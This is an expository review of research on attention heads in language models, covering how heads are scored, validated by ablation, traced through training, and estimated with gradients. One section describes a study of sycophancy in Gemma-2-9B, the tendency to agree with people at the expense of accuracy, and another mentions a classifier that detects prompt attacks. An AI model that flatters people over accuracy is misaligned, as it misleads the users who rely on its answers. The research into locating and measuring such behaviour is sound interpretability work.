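When researchers don't know in advance what to look for in a head's output, they can train a classifier to find it. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for four models that answer questions about several images at once. They scored each head in two ways. A "pointer" head places most of its attention on the image the question refers to. To find "writer" heads, they trained a small network for each head to identify that image from the head's output alone.

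The best pointer heads pointed to the right image 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. In each model, only 35 to 47 heads were among both the 100 best pointers and the 100 best writers. Two unrelated rankings of the roughly 1,150 heads would share about nine of their top 100, so the scores are related, but they still produce very different shortlists.

Another approach feeds the activity of all heads into a single classifier. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) predict whether an answer is right from how widely each head spreads its attention. They measure this spread as 1 − Σⱼ aⱼ², where aⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j. The measure is 0 when all the attention falls on one position and approaches 1 when the head spreads it over many. For example, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give about 0.49.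 Calculating the measure adds less than 1% overhead to producing the answer.

The plain average over all heads, which needs no training, ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 74% of the time across five models and five datasets. Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a logistic regression that gives every head its own coefficient, but these coefficients may be a poor ranking of the heads. If two heads spread their attention on the same difficult questions, the regression may give one a large coefficient and the other zero, because its training penalises nonzero coefficients. Ostmeier and colleagues did not ablate any heads, and did not need to in order to predict errors.

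Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, used a classifier to choose attention heads. They treated attention patterns in three code-writing models as images, grouped each head's patterns into clusters, and trained the classifier to predict from the cluster labels whether the model's next token would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. They then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to estimate how much each head contributed to the classifier's predictions.

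These Shapley values differ from the ones for ablation. In the ablation formula, v(S) is the language model's performance with only the heads in S active. In SHAP, v(S) is the classifier's prediction from only the labels of the heads in S, and the language model runs unchanged. A head can therefore get a large value because its attention changes on difficult inputs, even if removing it would not change the language model's performance.

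The table compares what these scores require. A single-head sweep runs every text once per head.

| Score | Input | Output for each head | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching and copying | repeated random tokens | attention to the repeated match; rise in the copied token's logit | one run per sequence |
| Retrieval score | long texts with a hidden fact | share of the fact's tokens copied | one generated answer per text |
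| QRScore | a question and documents | attention from the question to the relevant document | one run per prompt |
| Direct logit attribution, LOCOS and the influence score | prompts with a known answer | contribution to the answer's logit, with or without weighting | one run per prompt |
| Eigenvalue score | weights only | a number from −1 to 1 | no runs |
| Trained classifiers | labelled examples | accuracy, coefficient or SHAP value | one run per example, plus training |

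Classifiers can lose much of their compute advantage over ablation because they need so many examples. Katzy and colleagues collected patterns from 110,000 inputs per model, in addition to those they used to train the network that encodes the patterns. Their largest model has 1,920 heads, so 110,000 runs would be enough to ablate every head, one at a time, on 57 inputs.

### From a score to an effect

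Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before they began testing large language models this way. Kadem and Zheng trace the dispute to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused serious errors.

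Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). In Kadem and Zheng's account, they distinguished whether an explanation looks sensible to people from whether it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Attention can look sensible without correctly describing what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) turned the question of correctness into tests. Removing the components that an explanation identifies as important should damage performance, and removing the others should not.

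Much of that dispute was about which *words* a prediction depends on, but high attention weights don't always identify important heads either. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues (2019) found that removing some heads with high average attention weights had a negligible effect. This is partly because a head's output also depends on its value vectors, so a head can attend to the right token and write nothing useful.

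Scores based on a head's output have a similar weakness. A classifier may find information in the output that no later part of the model uses. Direct logit attribution leaves out a head's effects through later heads. The head that marks "Dursley" as following "Mrs" may add nothing to the logit of "Dursley", yet the induction head depends on it. The previous-token head also scores low on prefix matching, because it attends to the previous token and not to an earlier match.

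Gema and colleagues compared their LOCOS ranking with one from activation patching. The two top-10 lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and 3 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the LOCOS heads matter as a group and that the list should not be used to rank heads by individual importance.

### What happens when researchers ablate the high scorers

Heads with high retrieval scores matter for the task used to compute those scores. Wu and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads in several models and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random heads. With 50 retrieval heads off, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on new needle tests. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. In Mistral-7B, removing retrieval heads also hurt answers to questions about recent news articles but hardly affected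 answers from memory.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) repeated the test in two newer models. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, and switching off 58 in Qwen2.5 reduced it from 100% to 58%. Switching off the same number of random heads in each model had no effect. This is strong evidence that the groups contain heads the models need for copying a needle, but it doesn't show that every head in a group matters. The random heads also may not have been matched to the retrieval heads by layer.

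The advantage shrinks when the answer is not a literal copy. Gema and colleagues tested this on six models, scoring answers by their overlap with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead of replacing a head's output, they replaced its query vector with an average, so the head kept writing but its attention no longer depended on the current token. In Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows:

| Heads ablated | Answer score (0.401 when intact) |
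|---|---|
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 5 by retrieval score | 0.406 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Random heads, various numbers | 0.358–0.402 |

Part of the difference comes from comparing the needle with the surrounding text. When Gema and colleagues kept this comparison but used attention weights instead of logit contributions, ablating the top 50 heads still reduced the score to 0.148. The two versions performed about equally in two other models, and in Gemma-3-27B, ablating the heads chosen by the attention version reduced the score more. Including what a head writes therefore made the method more reliable, but did not improve it in every model.

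LOCOS also risks circularity because it selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing such heads lowers that logit almost by definition. Gema and colleagues checked this by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near the level seen when ablating random heads. But a head that *lowers* the answer's logit from inside the needle also gets a negative score, so this control does not fully rule out circularity. A better sign is that ablating the top LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near their normal levels.

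In the image experiments, Park and colleagues found that ablating heads that were both pointers and writers caused the most consistent damage. Heads that met only one criterion were harder to distinguish from random heads. Requiring both takes little extra work and seems a sensible way to shorten a list of heads before ablation.

Katzy and colleagues tested the classifier-based selection by zeroing up to 800 heads. They chose heads with the most positive, most negative or near-zero SHAP values, or chose at random, and evaluated each selection on 1,000 tokens the model had predicted correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values increased the number of correct predictions, by as much as 271 in the largest model, but zeroing more of them made every correct prediction wrong. Zeroing random heads or heads with near-zero values caused a more gradual decline.

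The extreme values therefore identify heads that matter as a large group. But the improvement and the collapse both occurred whether the values were positive or negative, so the sign did not indicate whether a head helped or harmed the model. The collapse took 100 to 400 of the 720 heads in the smallest model, so it is weak evidence about any particular head. The gain of 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000 cases, also depends on a sample in which half the original predictions were wrong, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose.

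Bouger and colleagues found much smaller effects. They ablated the six heads with the highest influence scores and measured F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 fell by 0.014 for the heads most influential on detected attacks and by 0.009 for those most influential on harmless prompts. When they scored heads using only the projection onto the logits, F1 fell by 0.009 and 0.015, so the more complicated score had no consistent advantage. These small changes are hard to interpret because they reported no comparison with random heads. The classifier has only 144 heads, so ablating each one would have been a practical way to check the ranking.

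A shortlist can also leave out a head that matters. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model the same social situations with different instructions about its personality, and compared the heads on six measures, including how widely each head spread its attention and how large its output was. They then ablated all 96 heads in six of the model's layers.

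Of all 96 heads, one in layer 30 had the most specific effect on sycophantic responses, yet it did not stand out on any of the six measures. A head in layer 26 had the largest shift in attention between the sycophantic and neutral conditions, but removing it barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues think its attention shifts because earlier layers have already produced the sycophantic state. Two other heads that they had expected to drive particular kinds of sycophancy also had almost no effect.

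The missed head was specific to sycophancy, but that does not mean it controlled the behaviour. Ablating the ten most important heads together produced less than 5% of the change caused by removing a whole layer's output. The researchers also tested only about a seventh of the heads in one model, so their results can't show how often attention scores miss important heads. Estimating that rate requires ablating heads with low scores as well as high ones.

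## Evidence from how heads form during training

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning in the large models they had not ablated, using evidence of when the heads appear during training. They studied snapshots of 34 models saved at different points in training and made six arguments, only one of which uses ablation.

Ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Snapshots from earlier in training can show whether the behaviour appeared when the head formed.

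### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied, several things changed together early in training. They place this change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for large models, or 1–2% of the way through training, and at 1 to 3 billion tokens for their small models. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly in the same window. The training loss, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, briefly fell faster and left a visible bump in the curve. They call this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

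They also compared the models' predictions directly. For each snapshot, they recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and then reduced these losses to the two dimensions along which the snapshots varied most. In these two dimensions, each model's path through training turned sharply during the phase change. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

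In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better during the change at predicting the end of "Dursleys" once the name had occurred before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

A change in the training settings does not seem to explain the timing of the phase change. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up overlaps with the start of the phase change in the small models. But the one-layer model had the same warm-up and no phase change. The small models also showed the same pattern when trained only on internet books.

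### Smeared keys

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed a head in an earlier layer. In the modified models, each head's key at a position is a mixture of the ordinary keys at that position and the one before:

**k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁**

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)) converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. If α is −2, the key at "Dursley" is about 12% the ordinary key for "Dursley" and 88% the ordinary key for "Mrs". This lets a single head find "Dursley" when the text reaches "Mrs" again.

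One-layer models with these "smeared keys" went through the phase change and gained in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never developed. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than otherwise identical controls. In-context learning improved when the induction heads formed, even when they formed early. If the heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might still have come at the usual time.

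This experiment rules out the possibility that in-context learning improves after a fixed amount of training whatever heads the model has, and shows that a second layer is not essential. But smeared keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose, so they may help with more than induction. The modified models also had only one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain, and that larger models may well have other mechanisms.

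*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) makes induction heads less necessary by giving a model a separate component for copying from its context. At 1.7 billion parameters, the attention layers of such a model had 4 induction heads when tested on a sequence of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. It still copied random sequences better than the ordinary models did. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies when another component can also copy.

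### The remaining arguments and their grades

The ablations provide the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation. In models without MLPs, this makes the heads' contributions to the logits add up, apart from the final rescaling, so ablating a head measures its share quite directly. With MLPs, the contributions no longer simply add, so Olsson and colleagues treat those results as only suggestive. In their six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from ablating the others.

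Their fourth argument uses examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract work. One attends to the matching words when an English sentence is followed by its French and German translations. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On such problems, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if it had ignored type. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of the model's in-context learning they provide.

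The fifth argument is that such generality is plausible because the same matching and copying could support translation if an induction head compared meanings instead of exact tokens. In a comment published with the original paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported independently testing the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. Replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule for exact matches recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. Extending the rule to also match the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, so literal matching left about a quarter of the difference unexplained.

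The last argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. The phase change, the gain in in-context learning and the formation of induction heads look much the same in both, so the mechanism is probably the same too.

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for small and large models. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning:

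| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | blank |
| Induction heads do abstract tasks | blank | blank | plausibility |
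| The mechanism could generalise | weak, mechanistic | blank | blank |
| Small models resemble large ones | blank | blank | analogy |
| **Overall** | **strong, causal** | **medium, causal** | **medium, correlational** |

The evidence that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning is graded strong and causal overall for both kinds of small model. For large models it is graded medium, and is correlational and mechanistic. The table has no grade for ablations of large models under either this claim or the claim that induction heads contribute the majority of in-context learning. For the majority claim, the overall grade of "medium" for large models depends almost entirely on the heads and the ability appearing together during training, because no other argument is graded above "weak".

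### Other explanations for the coincidence

Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may have a common cause. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and many other kinds to form at once. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads available for other mechanisms. They reply that two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models without some causal connection, and that induction heads are the simplest candidate. This argument works better against chance than against a common cause. The smeared-key result is stronger evidence against a common cause, since a one-layer model cannot combine heads across layers and still improved. But it only shows what is sufficient in a tiny model, and a large one may also use other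 mechanisms.

The snapshots of the large models are also too far apart to show which change came first. Olsson and colleagues saved each small model 200 times, about every 50 million tokens, so a phase change lasting 2 billion tokens covers about 40 snapshots. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next no earlier than 4.3 billion, so at most one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion, and two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence seen at so few points is weaker evidence.

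A mechanism can also change after it forms, even while the score stays near 0.4 nats. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so the same further gain by the 500th is probably harder to achieve and may need additional mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues think the evidence for their claim is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. The score is also nearly the same in a two-layer model and in the 13-billion-parameter one, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The score therefore leaves out much of what large models do better with context.

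Olsson and colleagues argue for extrapolating from small models to large ones by asking where the mechanism would change, and why none of their measurements show it. Their appendix does show some differences, however. Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models, where many later layers can process their output further. Models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that find earlier matches but make the matched token less likely. These differences weaken the analogy between small and large models, though they don't prove that another mechanism takes over. The researchers also advise caution about extrapolating over so large a range.

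### Public checkpoints

Later researchers could use models released with many more checkpoints. The Pythia models have 154 per size, covering 300 billion tokens, according to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026).

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads at 8 checkpoints in each of 7 Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens), close to the earlier estimate, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Accuracy on tasks with solved examples began to rise at about the time induction heads formed. It kept rising throughout training, while the induction heads' scores levelled off or fell slightly, so stronger induction heads cannot explain the later gains. The scores of function-vector heads rose over the same period, but this is also a correlation,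 measured at only eight checkpoints.

The same paper argues that function-vector heads develop from induction heads. If so, a head's function can change during training, and its score at the phase change is a poor guide to its role in the finished model.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) extends causal measurements over training to larger models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, which are about half the size of the largest model in the original study. It reports causal copying scores across checkpoints for the strongest heads that copy individual tokens and the strongest that copy whole concepts. These scores measure the heads' effect on copying but not their contribution to in-context learning.

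### Controlling part of the circuit

More frequent snapshots can show the order of events, but finding the cause requires changing something during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) does this by "clamping", which means fixing part of a model's computation at its ideal value from the start and letting the model learn the rest. The experiments use two-layer attention-only models. Each model is shown two images with arbitrary labels, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, and has to give the third image's label.

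Without clamping, the model spent a long time choosing between the two labels at about 50% accuracy. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Singh and colleagues traced the drop to three parts of the circuit:

- a first-layer head attends to the previous item and copies it forward
- a second-layer head matches the current image against that information
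- the second-layer head copies the correct label to the output

When everything needed for matching was already in place, the model's copying improved smoothly during training. Matching also improved almost smoothly when the other two parts were clamped. The sudden drop came from learning the parts together. Performance depends roughly on the product of the three, so improving one part achieves little while the others are poor. If each part is at 0.1 of its full strength, the product is 0.001, and if each is at 0.9, the product is 0.73.

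Giving the model perfect previous-token attention from the start left the shape of the phase change much the same, so slow learning of that attention pattern cannot be the only cause. Using more labels slowed only the copying part but delayed the whole phase change. The timing in this task therefore depends on learning to copy as well as on connecting two layers. The experiment cannot show how much in-context learning depends on induction heads in a language model, because the task requires copying a label from the context.

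The experiment also shows that heads can form even if the finished model does not need them. Ablating the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, and ablating any other had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, each head learned the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together.

### Changing the training text

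Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested induction heads in language models by changing what the models read. They first estimated how much each training text z contributed to a head's behaviour:

**influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f**

L(z) is the loss on the text z, f measures the head's behaviour, and ∇ is a gradient, which describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the head's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss. The influence is large when learning from z would change the weights in a direction that strongly affects f. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense.

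Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, deleting or duplicating up to 10% of the texts around the time induction heads form. Deleting influential texts delayed the formation of the heads, and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to random texts had little effect. The in-context learning score moved in the same direction as the heads. The random controls rule out the amount of text as the explanation. But repetitive text can also teach other parts of the model to use repetition, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes.

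Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that more induction activity did not reliably improve performance on tasks with solved examples. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters with the same amount of compute, on natural text alone or mixed with short copying exercises, such as a sequence of 20 random tokens repeated once. The exercises increased induction-head activity, but at 1 billion parameters the best mixture averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for natural text alone, and natural text gave the best results on a second set of 19 tasks.

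Sabry and Belz also ablated the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. This hurt performance more than ablating matched random heads, and the largest relative drop occurred in models trained only on natural text. They conclude that the exercises spread copying over more heads, which are partly redundant. Their results rule out the prediction that strengthening induction heads will improve in-context learning in general. The results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by loss instead of task accuracy.

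### Removing the incentive to copy

The two measures give clearly different results in an experiment by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred, the model still reads the next "Dursley" after "Mrs" but gets no training signal for predicting it. The exclusion removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

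After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the poor copying.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks whose answers the model normally has to produce without copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. By the end of training, the model with weakened copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the correct answer also appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded these cases, the model with weakened copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both began to acquire the ability at similar times.

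On the usual comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens, however, the ordinary model improved suddenly and the other got worse. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the comparison to tokens that an induction head could not predict, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems mainly to reflect copying, and a model can learn more abstract tasks from examples without it.

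This is strong evidence against treating the phase change as the start of in-context learning in general. Induction heads may still play a role, because the altered model had some, though they were fewer and weaker. A harsher version also left out near matches, and so removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, it did worse than the ordinary model on 17. With repeated answers excluded, it did better on 16 of 26. Leaving out so many tokens may also prevent the model from learning useful things unrelated to copying, so neither result isolates the contribution of the remaining induction heads. The main comparisons come from one training run per condition, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

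## Estimating every head's effect from gradients

Researchers can use gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each head on its own in a trained model, even one the size of OPT-66B. Estimating all of these effects together takes about as much compute as running the model three times on each text.

### From an ablation to a slope

Suppose a researcher multiplies a head's output A by a number ξ before adding it to the residual stream. The model is intact when ξ is 1, and the head contributes nothing when ξ is 0. The gradient ∂L/∂A describes how the loss L responds to a small change in each of the numbers in A. Near ξ = 1, the loss therefore changes at a rate of A · ∂L/∂A per unit of ξ. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to ξ = 0, the effect of removing the head would be

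**L(without the head) − L(intact) ≈ −A · ∂L/∂A**

For example, if a head's output is (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.2, −0.1), their dot product is −0.5, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.5 nats. A head writes a vector at every position in the text, so the researcher sums the products over all positions. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the head's output shrinks to zero, but the rate often varies, which makes the estimate less accurate.

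The gradients for all the heads come from one backward pass, the same calculation used to train a model. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, computing at each one how the loss depends on the residual stream. Each head adds its output to the stream, so a small change in a head's output affects the loss as much as the same change in the stream at that point. All 72 heads in a layer of OPT-66B therefore share one gradient vector at each position, and their estimates differ only because their outputs differ.

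A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the two together take about as much as three forward passes per text. A sweep of OPT-66B needs 4,608 forward passes per text, or roughly 1,500 times as much compute. The gradient method needs more memory, though, because the backward pass uses intermediate results that an ordinary run can discard.

### What the absolute value hides

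Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this product to decide which heads to prune. Their importance score is

**I(h) = average over texts of | A · ∂L/∂A |**

Bansal and colleagues used the same score for OPT-66B, with the loss measured only on the answer to each problem.

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative products on different texts would otherwise cancel out. If removing a head would raise the loss by 0.3 on half the texts and lower it by 0.3 on the other half, the plain average would be zero, although the head matters on every text. Averaging the absolute values gives a score of 0.3 instead.

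But a head that helps by 0.3 on every text also scores 0.3, and so does one that does the same amount of harm. When Michel and colleagues ablated the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder one by one, only 8 ablations changed translation quality significantly, and 4 of those improved it. A researcher who prunes the lowest-scoring heads first would tend to keep harmful heads like these until the end. Recording the plain average alongside the absolute one distinguishes all three cases and takes no extra runs.

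Michel and colleagues also divided each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. Scores of 3 and 4 in one layer become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another. The final ranking therefore reflects each head's score relative to others in its layer and does not show large differences between layers.

Pruning the lowest-ranked heads first removed 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT with no noticeable loss of performance. BERT is a language model with 144 heads, trained here to classify pairs of sentences. The gradient ranking was a better guide to pruning than ablating each head separately. This doesn't mean the estimate is more accurate than the measurement it approximates, because pruning removes many heads together and neither ranking measures their combined effect. Accuracy is also a coarse way to rank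 heads with small effects, since it changes only when an answer does, while the loss also reflects small changes in the model's confidence.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 as a fast approximation to activation patching. Let a be a head's output on the clean prompt, a′ its output on the contrasting prompt, and M the quantity of interest, such as the difference in logit between "Seattle" and "Rome". The estimated effect of patching the head is

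**M(patched) − M(clean) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a**

Setting a′ to zero gives the estimate for zero ablation again, with M in place of the loss. Setting it to the head's average output gives an estimate for mean ablation.

As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain, the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every head's output.
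2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every head's output again and compute M.
3. Run backwards from M to obtain the gradient at every head.

Each head then needs only a subtraction and a dot product, which take almost no time. Real patching would need a new forward pass for each head, because the later layers must be recomputed after each replacement. Attribution patching assumes that the output of these layers changes in proportion to the size of the change in the head, so one gradient is enough to estimate the effect of any replacement.

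Consider two heads in the same layer, with outputs of two numbers each at the final position. They share a gradient of (0.4, 0.3).

| Head | Clean output | Contrasting output | Estimated change in M if zeroed | Estimated change in M if patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| 9 | (0, 5) | (0.2, 5) | −1.5 | +0.08 |

For head 5, patching changes the output by (−3, 0), and −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, so "Seattle" should lose about 1.2 logits of its lead. Head 9 looks more important than head 5 when the replacement is zero, but it writes almost the same vector on both prompts, so it carries hardly any information about which landmark the prompt mentions. A gradient ranking therefore depends on the replacement value, just as a ranking from real ablations does.

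The method also requires a metric whose slope is not zero at the clean run. Syed and colleagues point out that this rules out KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the clean run. The slope there is zero, so every head would get a score of zero.

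Researchers can take the gradient on the contrasting prompt instead of the clean one. The two versions would agree if M responded in exact proportion to the change, so if they disagree, the estimates may be inaccurate. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, tried both versions on models that answer questions about images, to find the heads that drive internal features for spatial relations such as "above". For the contrasting run, they replaced the image with an average over many images. They describe the top heads as largely consistent between the two versions. In three examples they give, the top-three lists from the two versions have two, two and one heads in common.

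To check the ranking, Batra and colleagues looked at where the heads attended. The top heads attended to relevant parts of the image, while the lowest-ranked ones generally did not. This correlational evidence makes the ranking more plausible, but only patching the heads would test the estimated effects.

### The OPT-66B study

Bansal and colleagues applied the gradient score to the largest openly available model of its kind at the time. They needed the estimate only for the heads, because they could ablate the MLPs one by one. Their 14 tasks cover question answering, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

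The important heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the important MLPs were mostly in layer 31 or later. With zero or one solved example, removing any single MLP from the first 30 layers left accuracy about the same or improved it on the great majority of tasks. On two tasks, removing some later MLPs changed accuracy by as much as 20 points, sometimes increasing it.

They then removed heads in groups of 10%, starting with the lowest scores, and measured accuracy after each step. They ranked the heads separately for each task and each number of solved examples. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads, or some 3,200, were gone. Without solved examples, accuracy on two tasks was higher at that point than in the intact model. A smaller share of the MLPs could be removed before accuracy fell, about 20% without solved examples and 10% with them.

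Removing both kinds of component together had these effects:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

Some heads are important for many tasks. The head rankings for every pair of tasks were positively correlated, and a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks worked nearly as well on a new set of mathematics problems as that set's own ranking. The averaged ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

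How similar two tasks' head rankings appear depends heavily on the statistic used. Without solved examples, the ranking for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ranking for COPA, a test of cause and effect. Yet the two tasks shared 71% of their top 30% of heads, compared with about 30% for unrelated rankings. When Bansal and colleagues pruned heads by the ReCoRD ranking, accuracy on COPA held until half the heads were gone, but it had fallen sharply by the time 70% were gone. A shortlist can therefore contain most of the right heads and still leave out some that the model needs.

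For the same task with different numbers of solved examples, the average rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.41. So some of the important heads are the same even when the prompt has no examples. The score measures how much a head matters for answering the question, which includes reading it and recalling facts as well as using the examples.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the important heads were induction heads. They added up the prefix-matching scores of all the heads and tracked how much of this total remained as they removed the least important ones. Most of the total remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it began to fall steeply only after 40% were gone. If importance and prefix matching were unrelated, removing 20% of the heads would remove about 20% of the total. Heads with low importance therefore tend to have low prefix-matching scores.

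Copying scores fell quickly from the start, so even unimportant heads do a fair amount of copying. The overlap was also weaker for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, than for ReCoRD or for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Bansal and colleagues conclude that induction heads can support more sophisticated behaviour than literal copying, but that other heads can too. Their evidence here is an overlap between two scores, which does not show how much accuracy depends on the induction heads.

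### What removing the lowest-ranked heads validates

The pruning experiment actually removed the low-scoring heads from a 66-billion-parameter model, and removed them together. If many of them had been backups for one another, this would have damaged the model, while ablating them one at a time could have missed their importance. Average accuracy barely changed, so few essential functions on these tasks can have depended entirely on heads in the bottom 70%.

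The experiment provides much less evidence about the top of the ranking. About 1,400 heads remain at the 70% mark, and reordering them would not change any result up to that point, because none of them has been removed yet. The steep fall that follows shows that these heads matter as a group, but each 10% step removes about 460 heads, so the experiment cannot show whether the first-ranked head matters more than the hundredth, or whether a particular head belongs on a shortlist of 20.

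One result also suggests that the order was not the best possible. With 70% of the heads removed, accuracy on ReCoRD was higher with the average ranking than with ReCoRD's own, possibly because a single task gives a noisy estimate and averaging over 14 tasks reduces the noise.

### Comparisons with real patching

Checking the top of a gradient ranking requires patching the heads ranked there. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did so in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, for *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, a comparison of attention heads with human brain activity. The model had to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, where each letter stands for a word. The researchers scrambled the patterns in the prompts, restored each head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then estimated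 the same effects from gradients.

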